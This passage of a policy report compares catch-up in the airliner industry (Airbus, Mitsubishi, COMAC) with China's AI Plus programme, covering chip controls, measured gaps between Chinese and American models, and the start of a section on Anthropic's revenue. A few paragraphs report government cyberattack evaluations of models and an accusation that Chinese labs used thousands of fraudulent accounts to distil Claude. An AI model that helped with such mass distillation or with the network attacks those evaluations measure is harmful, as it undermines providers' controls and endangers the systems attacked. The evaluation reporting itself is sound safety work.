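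With this formula, a factory that builds q aircraft a month eventually has experience worth 25q aircraft, because at that level it loses as much experience each month as it gains. Its long-run experience therefore depends on its current rate of production. A factory that builds three aircraft a month levels off at 75 aircraft' worth of experience, whether it has built 200 in total or 2,000.

Lockheed's deliveries fell from 41 in 1974 to 8 in 1978. Putting its yearly deliveries into the formula gives a stock of experience equal to roughly 57 aircraft at the end of 1974 and 30 at the end of 1978, although Lockheed delivered another 60 aircraft in between. At a learning rate of 36 per cent, each aircraft would have needed about 50 per cent more labour at the end of 1978 than at the end of 1974. Stopping production completely for one year would raise the labour needed per aircraft by about 37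 per cent.

Benkard also found that experience carried over only partly from the original TriStar to a later, shorter version, even though both came from the same factory. Irwin and Klenow found something similar for generations of memory chips. Benkard's evidence comes from one company with unusually unstable output, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. But a strategy that relies on learning from volume has to keep the volume up, and it loses part of the benefit each time the product changes.

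### Airbus

American manufacturers held more than 80 per cent of the world airliner market in the 1960s. The European companies that founded Airbus knew how to design aircraft. Britain had built the Comet and the Trident, France the Caravelle, and the two countries together the supersonic Concorde. But each national design sold too few copies to cover its costs.

In 1967 France, West Germany and Britain agreed to develop a shared short-haul wide-body, the A300, on condition that their three national airlines bought at least 75, according to FlightGlobal. The orders didn't come, and Britain withdrew in 1969, though the British firm Hawker Siddeley stayed on to make the wings. France and Germany formally set up Airbus in December 1970. Air France had signed up for six aircraft, and Lufthansa then ordered three.

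Airbus relied on other companies for its engines. Rolls-Royce had promised it a new one, but then concentrated on the engine it was developing for Lockheed's TriStar. According to Airbus's *Our History*, its technical director, Roger Béteille, responded by shrinking the A300 so that it could use an existing engine. He chose one from the American company General Electric (GE), with the French firm Snecma making part of it. The A300 was the first twin-engined wide-body, and Airbus says it cost airlines 20 per cent less per trip than its three-engined American rivals.

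Airbus sold almost nothing for 18 months from December 1975, and output fell to half an aircraft a month, but its managers refused to close the line. If Airbus forgot as fast as Lockheed did, the factory would have lost about half of its experience in an 18-month shutdown. Building half an aircraft a month wouldn't have preserved much of that experience either, so keeping the line open probably mattered more for holding designers, suppliers and customers together.

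Airbus next gambled on the A320, a smaller aircraft with fly-by-wire controls. In older airliners, cables and hydraulics linked the pilot's controls to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. In the A320, a computer reads the pilot's instructions and calculates how each surface should move. Only fighters and Concorde had used such controls before, though Airbus had tried electrical signals on less critical surfaces of the A310 and a later A300. Some managers wanted to build a long-range aircraft first, but Béteille argued that new technology belonged in a small short-haul jet. Short-haul jets make many more flights, airlines buy more of them, and mistakes cost less to correct, so the manufacturer gains experience faster.

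Béteille's argument is the best case in this industry for learning from wide use, and later events supported it. The A320 entered service in 1988, and Airbus put closely related controls into the much larger A330 and A340 a few years later. Boeing introduced its first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, in 1995. By the catch-up model's test, Airbus's own-innovation rate had clearly risen, because Boeing, the leader, was now adopting an advance that Airbus, the follower, had made first.

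Airbus made its first operating profit in 1990, 20 years after its founding. In 2003, after 33 years, it overtook Boeing in deliveries, with 305 aircraft to Boeing's 281.

Governments carried much of the risk, mainly through launch aid, a loan for developing a new model that Airbus repaid from sales. If the model sold badly, the government lost money. *WTO Appellate Body Confirms Landmark Decision Against $18 Billion in European Subsidies*, by the Office of the US Trade Representative, puts launch aid at about $15 billion over 40 years and other subsidies at $3 billion. The $15 billion is the face value of the loans, so the subsidy itself was smaller. These figures also come from one side of the dispute, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) later ruled that Boeing had received unlawful subsidies too.

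The WTO panel concluded that without launch aid Airbus could not have launched its aircraft "as and when it did" (quoted in Leeham News, 2010). Airbus might still have built some of them later, but the finding suggests that sales alone would not have paid for Airbus to reach the frontier by 2003. The A320's launch slipped by three years while the partners argued over money, even though Air France had already announced that it would buy 25.

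Integration remained difficult even for Airbus. Production of its double-decker A380 fell into crisis in 2005, partly because the company's national divisions had not worked together properly. Tom Enders, who took over Airbus in 2007, admitted that the company had underestimated how complex the aircraft was.

### Mitsubishi

Japan's aircraft industry started again after the Second World War by repairing American military aircraft. It built a propeller airliner, the YS-11, in the 1960s, and then grew mainly by making parts for other manufacturers. Japanese companies have had a central role in Boeing's 767, 777 and 787, according to SJAC (2026), the industry's trade association, and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries makes the 787's carbon-fibre wings. By 2019 the industry had sales of about ¥2 trillion a year.

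In 2008 Mitsubishi launched a regional jet with 70 to 90 seats, later named the SpaceJet, and planned to deliver the first one in 2013. The aircraft first flew in November 2015 and completed more than 3,900 hours of test flights. Airlines at one time had orders or options for over 400. Mitsubishi revised the schedule six times, stopped most of the work in 2020 and cancelled the programme in February 2023. By then it had spent about ¥1 trillion, according to Asia Business Daily's *'10 trillion won poured in'... Japan's Mitsubishi announces suspension after 15 years*.

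Mitsubishi presented a post-mortem in *完成機事業への取組みと課題* (2023), and two months later an aerospace subcommittee of METI, Japan's industry ministry, published another. The subcommittee thought Mitsubishi had done reasonably well at building the aircraft, but blamed much of the delay on inexperience with certification.

Regulators once relied mostly on physical tests, such as bending a wing until it breaks. Engineers can't physically test every state of an aircraft run by software, so the manufacturer also has to prove that it developed each system by a sound process, from the first requirement to the final check. Mitsubishi's last comparable experience was a business jet from around 1980. Before the SpaceJet flew, Mitsubishi had to stop manufacturing because it had not agreed with the regulator on how to prove compliance. In 2017 it moved electronic equipment and redesigned the wiring so that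 a single flood or explosion couldn't disable everything. A parts supplier rarely faces either problem, because Boeing writes the requirements, negotiates with the regulator and decides where the wires go.

Mitsubishi also had to act as a customer, buying about 80 per cent of the SpaceJet's equipment abroad, including the engines, and telling each supplier exactly what to build. It gave suppliers its requirements late and kept changing them, so prices stayed high and parts arrived late. Mitsubishi admitted that it had put near-term goals such as the first flight ahead of the programme as a whole, and that weak checks between design stages had led to rework after manufacturing had begun. It hired foreign certification experts too late. Its president, Seiji Izumisawa, said there had been no experienced engineers.

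The government lacked experience too. Japan's aviation regulator set up a review centre for the project in 2004 and expanded it to 73 people, according to METI slides. The regulator also invited American officials to Japan for advice. Meanwhile, the required standard was rising. METI's subcommittee estimated that manufacturers needed about five years from launch to type certificate in the 1980s and 1990s, and eight or more after 2000.

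Inexperience was one of several causes. Mitsubishi had expected American pilots' unions to relax their limits on the size of regional jets, and they didn't, so it would have needed a lighter version for its main market. The certification work was about 70 per cent complete in 2023, and finishing it would have cost about ¥100 billion a year for several more years. The Japanese government had provided roughly ¥50 billion, about a twentieth of the project's cost, mostly for research into component technologies. European governments might well have kept such a programme alive. With enough money Mitsubishi would probably have got its certificate and the skill that goes with it, but it saw no way to earn the money back.

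Mitsubishi has since found cheaper ways to acquire that skill. In 2020 it bought the regional jet business of Canada's Bombardier, which came with type certificates and staff who dealt with foreign regulators. METI's subcommittee concluded that Japan could not develop an airliner on its own and should work with experienced foreign companies. The government later proposed a jointly developed airliner for the 2030s, with about ¥5 trillion of investment, according to FlightGlobal.

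### COMAC

China had more chances than Japan to practise final assembly. Workers in Shanghai put together 35 McDonnell Douglas airliners in the 1980s and 1990s, and Airbus has assembled A320s in Tianjin since 2009. The government founded COMAC in 2008 to design Chinese airliners. Its C919, a rival to the Airbus A320neo and the Boeing 737 MAX, received its Chinese type certificate in September 2022, and COMAC delivered the first aircraft that December.

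Airlines had received 43 C919s by the end of September 2026, 42 of which went to China's three big state-owned airlines, according to Global Times' *C919’s average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320’s level* (2026). Each aircraft flew 3.2 times a day on average, against 3.7 for the A320, so the airlines are using them for ordinary work. The C919's first international route, from Beijing to Ulaanbaatar in Mongolia, opened in August 2026.

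COMAC has plenty of orders. At the Zhuhai air show in December 2026 it announced 210 more for the C919, all from Chinese buyers, according to Gulf Times' *Chinese planemaker COMAC strikes domestic deals for 210 C919 jets* (2026). A leasing company took 100 of them, according to *Comac erhält Großaufträge für C919* (2026), from the German news site aero.de. But COMAC has delivered slightly less than one C919 a month since the first, a little slower than Airbus delivered its unpopular A300 in the 1970s. At COMAC's pace, the new orders alone would take about 19 years to fill. If COMAC also forgot as fast as Lockheed did, its experience would level off at that of a factory that had built about 23 aircraft.

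Engines are a large part of the problem. The C919 uses engines from CFM, a joint venture between GE and Safran, the French group that now includes Snecma. Airbus and COMAC both started with engines from GE and its French partner, but Airbus belonged to America's allies. Even so, Washington held up the CFM partnership in the early 1970s before approving it. In 2025 the American government suspended exports of the C919's engines for several weeks, a measure similar to its controls on chipmaking tools. According to *What's behind COMAC's slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?* by CAPA, an aviation research company, COMAC's deliveries fell by 35 per cent in 2026 as trade disputes restricted its supply of Western engines and avionics, though its programmes are also still maturing. China is developing its own engine for the C919, the CJ-1000A, but CAPA describes domestic alternatives as limited.

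Certification abroad is the other obstacle. European airlines can't fly the C919 until EASA, the European regulator, approves it. EASA has carried out test flights, and in April 2025 its director, Florian Guillermet, expected approval to take another three to six years, so 2028 at the earliest. CAPA points out that replacing foreign systems with Chinese ones would give China more control but could make foreign airlines harder to convince. A new engine would need its own approval.

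| | Airbus | Mitsubishi | COMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1970 | 2008 | 2008 |
| First delivery | 1974 | none | 2022 |
| Engines | American, partly French-made | American | American and French |
| Public money | about $18 billion over 40 years, mostly loans | about ¥50 billion | $49–72 billion by 2020 |
| Position | ahead of Boeing from 2003 | cancelled in 2023 | 43 C919s by September 2026 |

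The figure for COMAC is an estimate by Scott Kennedy of CSIS that covers all state-related support, and the three amounts are not strictly comparable. If it is right, China spent several times as much as Europe, without adjusting for inflation, before COMAC delivered its first C919. COMAC managed both to design a whole airliner and to get it certified at home, which Mitsubishi couldn't. Persistent funding, a regulator under the same government and state-owned airlines all helped. So far, COMAC looks like a follower that has learned to integrate other companies' systems but has not yet produced an advance that Airbus or Boeing would want to copy.

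### Who learns from use

Japan and China have flown large fleets of American and European airliners for decades, but learned little from this about designing them. When a part fails in service, the airline reports it to the manufacturer, which can change the design. Airbus therefore learned from the millions of A320 flights that Béteille wanted, whichever airline flew them. A parts maker also learns about the part it makes, and Mitsubishi did become very good at wings.

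Something similar may be true of AI. A hospital that uses a foreign model may give the model's developer useful records, and a company that adapts someone else's model for a factory learns mainly about the adaptation. Whoever trains the model decides what goes into it and can fix its faults in the next version. A diffusion-first strategy is therefore much more likely to raise capability in a country whose developers keep training new models, as China's do, than in one that only adopts foreign models.

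The barrier is probably lower in AI, however. AI models need no type certificate, and a team can train a new model in months instead of eight years. Its engineers can practise the whole job many times during a single airliner programme, provided they have the compute.

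## China's AI Plus programme and its model developers

Mitsubishi could make airliner parts but had trouble designing and certifying a whole airliner. China's AI companies don't have that problem, because they train complete models themselves. The government is running a national programme, AI Plus, to get those models widely used. If wide use makes a country better at inventing as well as copying, the effect should appear in these companies' sales, chips and test results.

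### What the State Council asked for

In its August 2025 opinions on AI Plus, the State Council (2025) called for China to combine AI deeply with six fields by 2027: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It also aimed for the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It gave no number for 2035, writing only that China would have fully entered a new stage of development, with an intelligent economy and a smart society.

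The Council did not define the penetration rate. Its smart devices include AI-equipped phones, computers, cars, home appliances and wearables, so China could get much of the way to 70 per cent simply through people replacing old phones. Chongqing, a municipality of about 32 million people, set targets of over 70 per cent by 2026 and over 80 per cent by 2027 in its AI Plus action plan of December 2025. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), which covers the 15th Five-Year Plan period, sets targets of over 90 per cent, as in the national programme, and a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan (about $35 billion). Chongqing's plan to reach 70 per cent a year ahead of the national target suggests that its officials either expect the target to be easy or have some freedom in how they count.

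The opinions support the flywheel less directly than their admirers suggest. The closest sentence concerns research in general, in a passage that also covers biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G. There the Council hoped for "demand for new applications eliciting [science and technology] innovation breakthroughs", the familiar idea that customers give researchers a reason to solve a problem. This is weaker than the Economic Daily's claim that using a model produces the data that improve it.

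The Council did provide for the data channel elsewhere, by asking for high-quality datasets built around applications and for ways to pay the people and companies that contribute data. It also called for national centres where companies can try out AI applications, more tolerance of failed trials, course credit for students who contribute to open-source projects, and state investors willing to wait for returns. For the models themselves, it wanted more basic theory, new architectures, cheaper training and larger computing clusters. AI Plus therefore includes its own frontier programme, though the Council set no date for matching the best American models.

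In a follow-up policy on manufacturing, the government wants industry to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models, along with specialised models for every sector, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. If ministries steer factories towards so few general-purpose models, the developers of those models will have a large captive market, which could help them a great deal if the factories pay well.

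### How widely Chinese companies use AI

According to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), the accounting firm KPMG found that 81 per cent of the Chinese companies it surveyed had deployed agents in their technology departments, against 69 per cent worldwide. A survey by the recruitment website Zhaopin, Peking University and others found that 97.5 per cent of professionals used AI at least weekly and 47.8 per cent used it daily, up 16.3 percentage points from a year earlier.

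These figures are weak evidence of AI use across China as a whole. The recruitment website surveyed professionals, who are more likely than farm workers to use chatbots, and Microsoft's estimate for all working-age people in China a year earlier was only 15.4 per cent. KPMG's comparison is with a global sample, not with the United States, and covers the department where one would expect agents first. An American think tank compared the two countries directly by surveying 1,181 Chinese and American firms. According to *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026), the think tank was impressed by China's AI in the physical world, meaning robots and manufacturing. That fits the emphasis of AI Plus, but it is not the same as leading in general-purpose models.

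Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms' Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* (2026) covers a September survey of 205 executives, almost half of whom reported disappointing returns. Many could not clearly calculate the return on their AI projects. This matters for the flywheel because a company that can't tell whether an AI project worked has no record of success or failure to pass on to the developer, and little reason to pay more next year. Xinhua reports that 51.3 per cent of companies had vague rules, or none, on who owns the intellectual property that AI generates at work.

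### Lin Junyang on the cost of delivery

On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and the start-up Zhipu held a conference in Beijing called AGI-Next, where several heads of Chinese model teams spoke. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American compute might be ten to a hundred times China's. Lin said American companies put a huge amount of their compute into next-generation research, whereas for Chinese teams "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute" (translated in ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026).

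Business Today's *Stretched thin* (2026) relays Bloomberg's version, in which delivery consumes most of the team's "resources", so the translations agree on the substance. Lin gave no percentage. "Delivery" may also cover more than inference, such as preparing the many versions of a model that customers have asked for. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so its model team probably has heavier obligations to customers than a research-minded company like DeepSeek does. But Lin was describing how his own team's resources were used, and it is hard to see what he would gain in Beijing by exaggerating how little capacity it had for research.

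The two handicaps multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that an American developer has ten times as much compute as a Chinese one and spends half of it on research, while the Chinese developer can spare only a fifth. The American developer then has 25 times as much compute for research. AI Plus is designed to raise Chinese demand for AI, which would increase that ratio unless China also added chips.

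Lin also put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders in the next three to five years at under 20 per cent, according to Business Today.

### What has come back

*Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, which advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China, argues that China's open AI strategy reinforces its industrial dominance. That may well be right, but whether the strategy also strengthens the companies that train the models depends on what they receive in return.

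China's model developers have not earned much revenue. Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their prospectuses disclosed their accounts. Zhipu took in 191 million yuan (about $27 million) in the first half of 2025 and spent about 1.6 billion yuan on research and development. MiniMax took in $53 million in the first nine months of that year and spent $180 million on research and development. Sales were growing fast at both companies, but they covered only about an eighth of Zhipu's research and development spending and less than a third of MiniMax's, before any other costs. Investors paid for the rest. Over 70 per cent of MiniMax's revenue came from outside mainland China, so most of it did not come from domestic diffusion.

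Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who now works at Tencent, told the same conference that American companies are more willing than Chinese ones to pay for software that makes their workers productive. Many Chinese teams therefore look for customers abroad. Chan adds that start-ups are especially short of capital as well as chips. Releasing a model's weights openly makes it harder to charge for the model and doesn't guarantee wide use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing centre, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot released in November 2025, had only a tenth as many downloads a month after release as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age.

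Even a popular product can fail to pay for better models if its maker can't get chips. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 to great excitement but soon stopped accepting new subscribers because it had run out of compute, according to *US-Chinese AI model*, the Mexican university UDLAP's summary of a South China Morning Post article.

The data channel has worked in at least one case, although users provided more of a hint than a dataset. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, recalled that after the company released GLM-4.5 in July 2025, users complained that it could not program a working version of the game Plants vs. Zombies from a single request. Zhipu found that real programming environments posed many problems that the model's training had not covered. Its researchers collected a large number of these environments and used the company's chips to train the model in them, with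 automatic checks on whether the code worked. The model's scores on software tests rose.

Customer requests can also divert a developer from frontier work. Lin said that phone makers asked for a model between Qwen's two smallest sizes, and that Korean and Pakistani users asked for support for their languages. Qwen's latest series covers 119 languages and dialects. Meeting these requests made Qwen useful to more people, which is the aim of diffusion, but each additional version takes engineers and compute that could have gone into a single stronger model.

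Yao was optimistic about talent. China has many strong researchers, and once someone proves that an idea works, they can reproduce it within months and often run it more efficiently. But he thought China had too few people willing to take very risky bets on unproven ideas. In the catch-up model, this describes a country with a high c and a modest d. Installing AI in factories would give China more engineers of a kind it already has in abundance. Labs can also lose their scarce researchers. EqualOcean reports that Lin resigned from Qwen on 4 March 2026 and that several core colleagues followed.

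### The shortage of chips

American export controls bar Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says that Nvidia's leading AI chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei also makes far fewer chips. Feith cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, that in 2026 American companies will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips and Huawei the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, a ratio of between 43 and 111 to one.

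This ratio covers only one year's new chips, and China's developers are not that far behind in the compute they can use. They still have the Nvidia chips they bought legally in earlier years. Some rent computers abroad, and some use smuggled chips, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security. American companies also sell or lease some of their chips to the rest of the world. People outside the companies can't be much more precise than Lin's range of ten to a hundred times. The lower end is more plausible for the compute in use, and the upper end for domestic supply if imports stopped completely.

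The Trump administration approved exports to China of Nvidia's H200, an older chip that is still better than most Chinese ones. The US commerce secretary confirmed that Nvidia had sold none there as of 22 April 2026, because the Chinese government had not let companies buy them. The blogger eyeonchina gives this account in *Where Are They Now* and adds that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from below 10 per cent in 2020 to 41 per cent in 2025. That is consistent with Huawei's tiny share of world output, since China is short of chips and 41 per cent of its market is still a small number.

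By blocking the H200, China gives up compute today to guarantee Huawei customers. As with SMIC's equipment suppliers, the diffusion argument may be stronger for Chinese chipmakers than for model developers, because every domestic buyer gives Huawei money and practice. But Egypt Independent quotes the consultant Paul Triolo as saying that model developers can't get domestic chips in volume, since American controls on chipmaking equipment also hold back the factories. GovConWire's *US Rules Create Chip Bottleneck for China's AI Push*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the shortage has discouraged many Chinese companies from attempting frontier AI.

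### How far behind the models are

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models run from almost nothing to nine months, partly because the estimators measure different things.

Epoch AI, an American research group, combines many tests into one index, on which GPT-5 scores 150 and the original GPT-4 about 126. An American model has held first place since 2023. In data up to early 2026, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. It later compared open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, with closed ones, and found that the open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months and eight points since January 2026. The later comparison covers a different group of models over a much shorter period, so it does not show that China gained three months.

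The size of a lag also depends on whether one measures it backward or forward. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Epoch AI's scores give an example of each. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and Chinese models took until April 2026, over eight months, to reach that score. The two measures would agree if the frontier rose smoothly, but it rises in jumps, so a follower that has just matched one jump looks close by the first measure even though it may need much longer to match the next.

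The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, and the frontier rose only about eight points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A difference of two or three months between estimates may therefore be measurement error.

CAISI (2026) used a method from school examinations to test DeepSeek V4 Pro. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that

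chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A student whose ability matches a question's difficulty answers it correctly half the time. CAISI estimated the models' abilities (θ) and the tasks' difficulties (δ) together from the results, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had roughly 13 times the odds. GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier.

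In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI's result differs largely because it used different tests. It fixed its list beforehand and included tasks that no developer could have trained on. On OTIS-AIME, a mathematics test with publicly available problems, DeepSeek V4 solved 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 solved 100 per cent. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. Public tests make a trailing model look closer to the leader because developers may train on similar problems, and because the 100 per cent ceiling hides how far ahead the leader is.

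*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured only the ability to carry out cyberattacks. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks on a whole network, which demand long planning, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 about level with a February model on cyber tasks. AISI warned that its results couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the large jumps that two American models made in April 2026.

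The Chinese models were also cheaper in the institute's test. At list prices, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Such low prices greatly help diffusion, but DeepSeek would need to sell about 70 times as many of these runs as Anthropic to earn the same revenue.

Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, intensified the argument in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end work such as building web pages on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up in frontier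 AI, but that K3 still trailed both models in the overall ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

A week after the release, government testers found a wider gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. K3 was clearly better at cybersecurity than earlier Chinese models but had not caught up with the American ones. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that K3 was six months behind overall, and at least four. He thought the lag was shorter than before but that "the months are denser now", meaning that each month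 of lag represents a larger gap in capability.

The gap between American and Chinese models looks smallest when it is measured as a percentage. Stanford University, using Arena's votes, put the American lead in 2026 at 2.7 per cent. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3 per cent by October.

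A percentage gap between Arena scores has no natural meaning because the scale has no true zero. If the leader scores 1,500 and the follower 1,460, the gap is 2.7 per cent, and by the usual formula people would prefer the leader's answer about 56 per cent of the time. Subtracting 1,000 points from every score would widen the gap to 8 per cent without changing how often people prefer the leader. The votes do measure how much ordinary users notice the difference between models. Users evidently notice little difference on everyday questions, which favours diffusion, but only a small part of the votes concern the difficult tasks that would matter most for AI research.

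| Source | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models on a broad index, 2023 to early 2026 | 7 months (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models on the same index, from January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields, some private tests, April 2026 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek | The same model on tests DeepSeek chose | about 2 months |
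| UK AISI | Open-weight models on cyberattacks, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| thezvi | Kimi K3, a personal estimate, July 2026 | 6 months |
| Stanford | User votes, 2026 | 2.7 per cent |

Most independent measurements of the time lag put Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones, but they compare only publicly available models. If an American company keeps a stronger model private for several months, its lead is larger than any of these measurements show.

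### Why so little compute has gone so far

Epoch AI's data include estimates of the compute used in each model's training run, but not in the experiments beforehand. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with about 4.2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of what OpenAI used for the original GPT-4, and it scored about 19 points higher. Compared with Kimi K2 Thinking, GPT-5 used about 16 times as much compute and scored five points higher, while xAI's Grok 4 used about 120 times as much and scored two points higher. The compute figures for the American models are rough guesses, but even if they are far off, Moonshot still got much more out of its training compute.

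Some of this is genuine engineering. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, told the Beijing conference that his team had doubled what it got from each piece of training text by using Muon, an optimiser, which is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters as it learns. The American researcher Keller Jordan had published Muon in 2024, and Moonshot worked out how to keep it stable in a model with a trillion parameters. Lin thought that a shortage of chips encouraged this sort of work, since a company with plenty has little reason to redesign its algorithms and hardware together. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same habit of building around compute limits across China's AI industry. In the catch-up model, absorbing Muon belongs in c and stabilising it belongs in d.

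Published ideas let followers avoid repeating the leader's failures. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI didn't publish the method, but it had shown that the approach worked. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Premier Li Qiang had announced AI Plus in March 2024, but the State Council set its adoption targets only in August 2025, so those targets can't explain why China's lag was already short.

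Distillation supplies some of the rest. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and tasks, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. The stronger model's answers reflect years of experiments on what makes a good answer, so the developer can skip many of those experiments. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If an exchange averaged 2,000 tokens (word fragments), the total would be about 32 billion tokens, or 0.2 per cent of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Distillation on that scale can't replace the first stage of training, when a model absorbs general knowledge from huge amounts of text, but it could help a lot with the later stage, when the model learns to reason and use tools. This fits thezvi's judgement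 that Kimi K3 was closer to the frontier in its later training than in its first stage.

Chinese scholars object to the accusation. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that distillation is widely accepted in the industry and that the word "theft" turns a commercial dispute into a security threat. Companies do routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but the dispute is over whether a rival may do it against the owner's terms. Whether American companies can stop rivals from doing it matters more to the race than whether it is legal.

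Nobody outside the companies knows how much efficiency, published ideas, distillation and smuggled chips each contributed to Chinese developers' progress. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek adapted V4 to run on Huawei chips, while American officials say DeepSeek trained it on banned Nvidia ones. DeepSeek's technical report on V4 does not state which chips it used for training. If the officials are right, Huawei's chips are good enough to serve a Chinese model to customers but not yet the first choice for training one.

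Domestic use of AI explains little of the short lag. The clearest gain since the State Council set its targets is in cyberattacks, where the institute's estimate of the gap fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. It is hard to see how using AI in hospitals and factories would teach a model to break into a network. Better general programming skill is a more likely cause, and developers can get that from automatically checked exercises and from stronger models.

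### Why the lag may widen

At the January conference, Tang Jie warned that the gap with American models might still be widening, because American developers keep their best work closed while China's openly published models make it feel closer than it is. In July, Kimi K3 made this warning look too gloomy, but by late November pessimism had returned. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) writes that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind and blames export controls, domestic chips and software that are still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation.

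The crackdown began in the spring. The White House science office issued a memorandum on curbing distillation, both houses of Congress took up bills, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set up a joint system to counter it, according to Fudan University. In July the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions on Chinese companies that illicitly train on the outputs of American models. These measures are meant to reduce c, the rate at which a follower absorbs frontier advances. In the basic catch-up model, where the frontier grows at g = 1 and the follower only copies, a lag of seven months implies a c of 1.27 and a lag of nine months a c of about 0.9. A fall in c of about 30 per cent would be enough to produce the forecast lag of nine months. If the frontier has also doubled its speed, which by itself would shorten the lag in months, c would have to fall by more than half.

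The forecast could easily be wrong. Moonshot released K3 about three months after the crackdown began, and the percentage gap kept shrinking until at least October. American companies will struggle to tell distillers from heavy customers, especially when a distiller spreads its questions over thousands of accounts. Huawei's output should also grow, and every improvement in efficiency lets China do more with the chips it has.

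If the controls do work, how far each developer falls back will show how much progress it can make on its own. AI Plus would help Chinese developers in two ways, by guaranteeing domestic chipmakers a market and by persuading Chinese companies to pay for models. The accounts of Zhipu and MiniMax suggest that the second had barely started when they listed. Moonshot's closed subscription page suggests that, for now, having more customers would not allow it to do more research.

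## American frontier developers: revenue, compute and AI that does AI research

American developers are better placed than Moonshot to use customer growth to advance their research, because their customers pay well and no government stops them from buying the best chips. They sell access to their models, spend the revenue on compute, use the compute to build better models, and sell more. This revenue loop depends on diffusion. The same companies also use their best models internally for AI research, and that research loop may need very little diffusion.

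### Sales and compute at Anthropic

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which has been preparing to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus for investors, is dated 26 October, and the company added its third-quarter results a week later. American law makes a company liable for false statements in such a document, so these figures are more trustworthy than the leaks outsiders relied on before.

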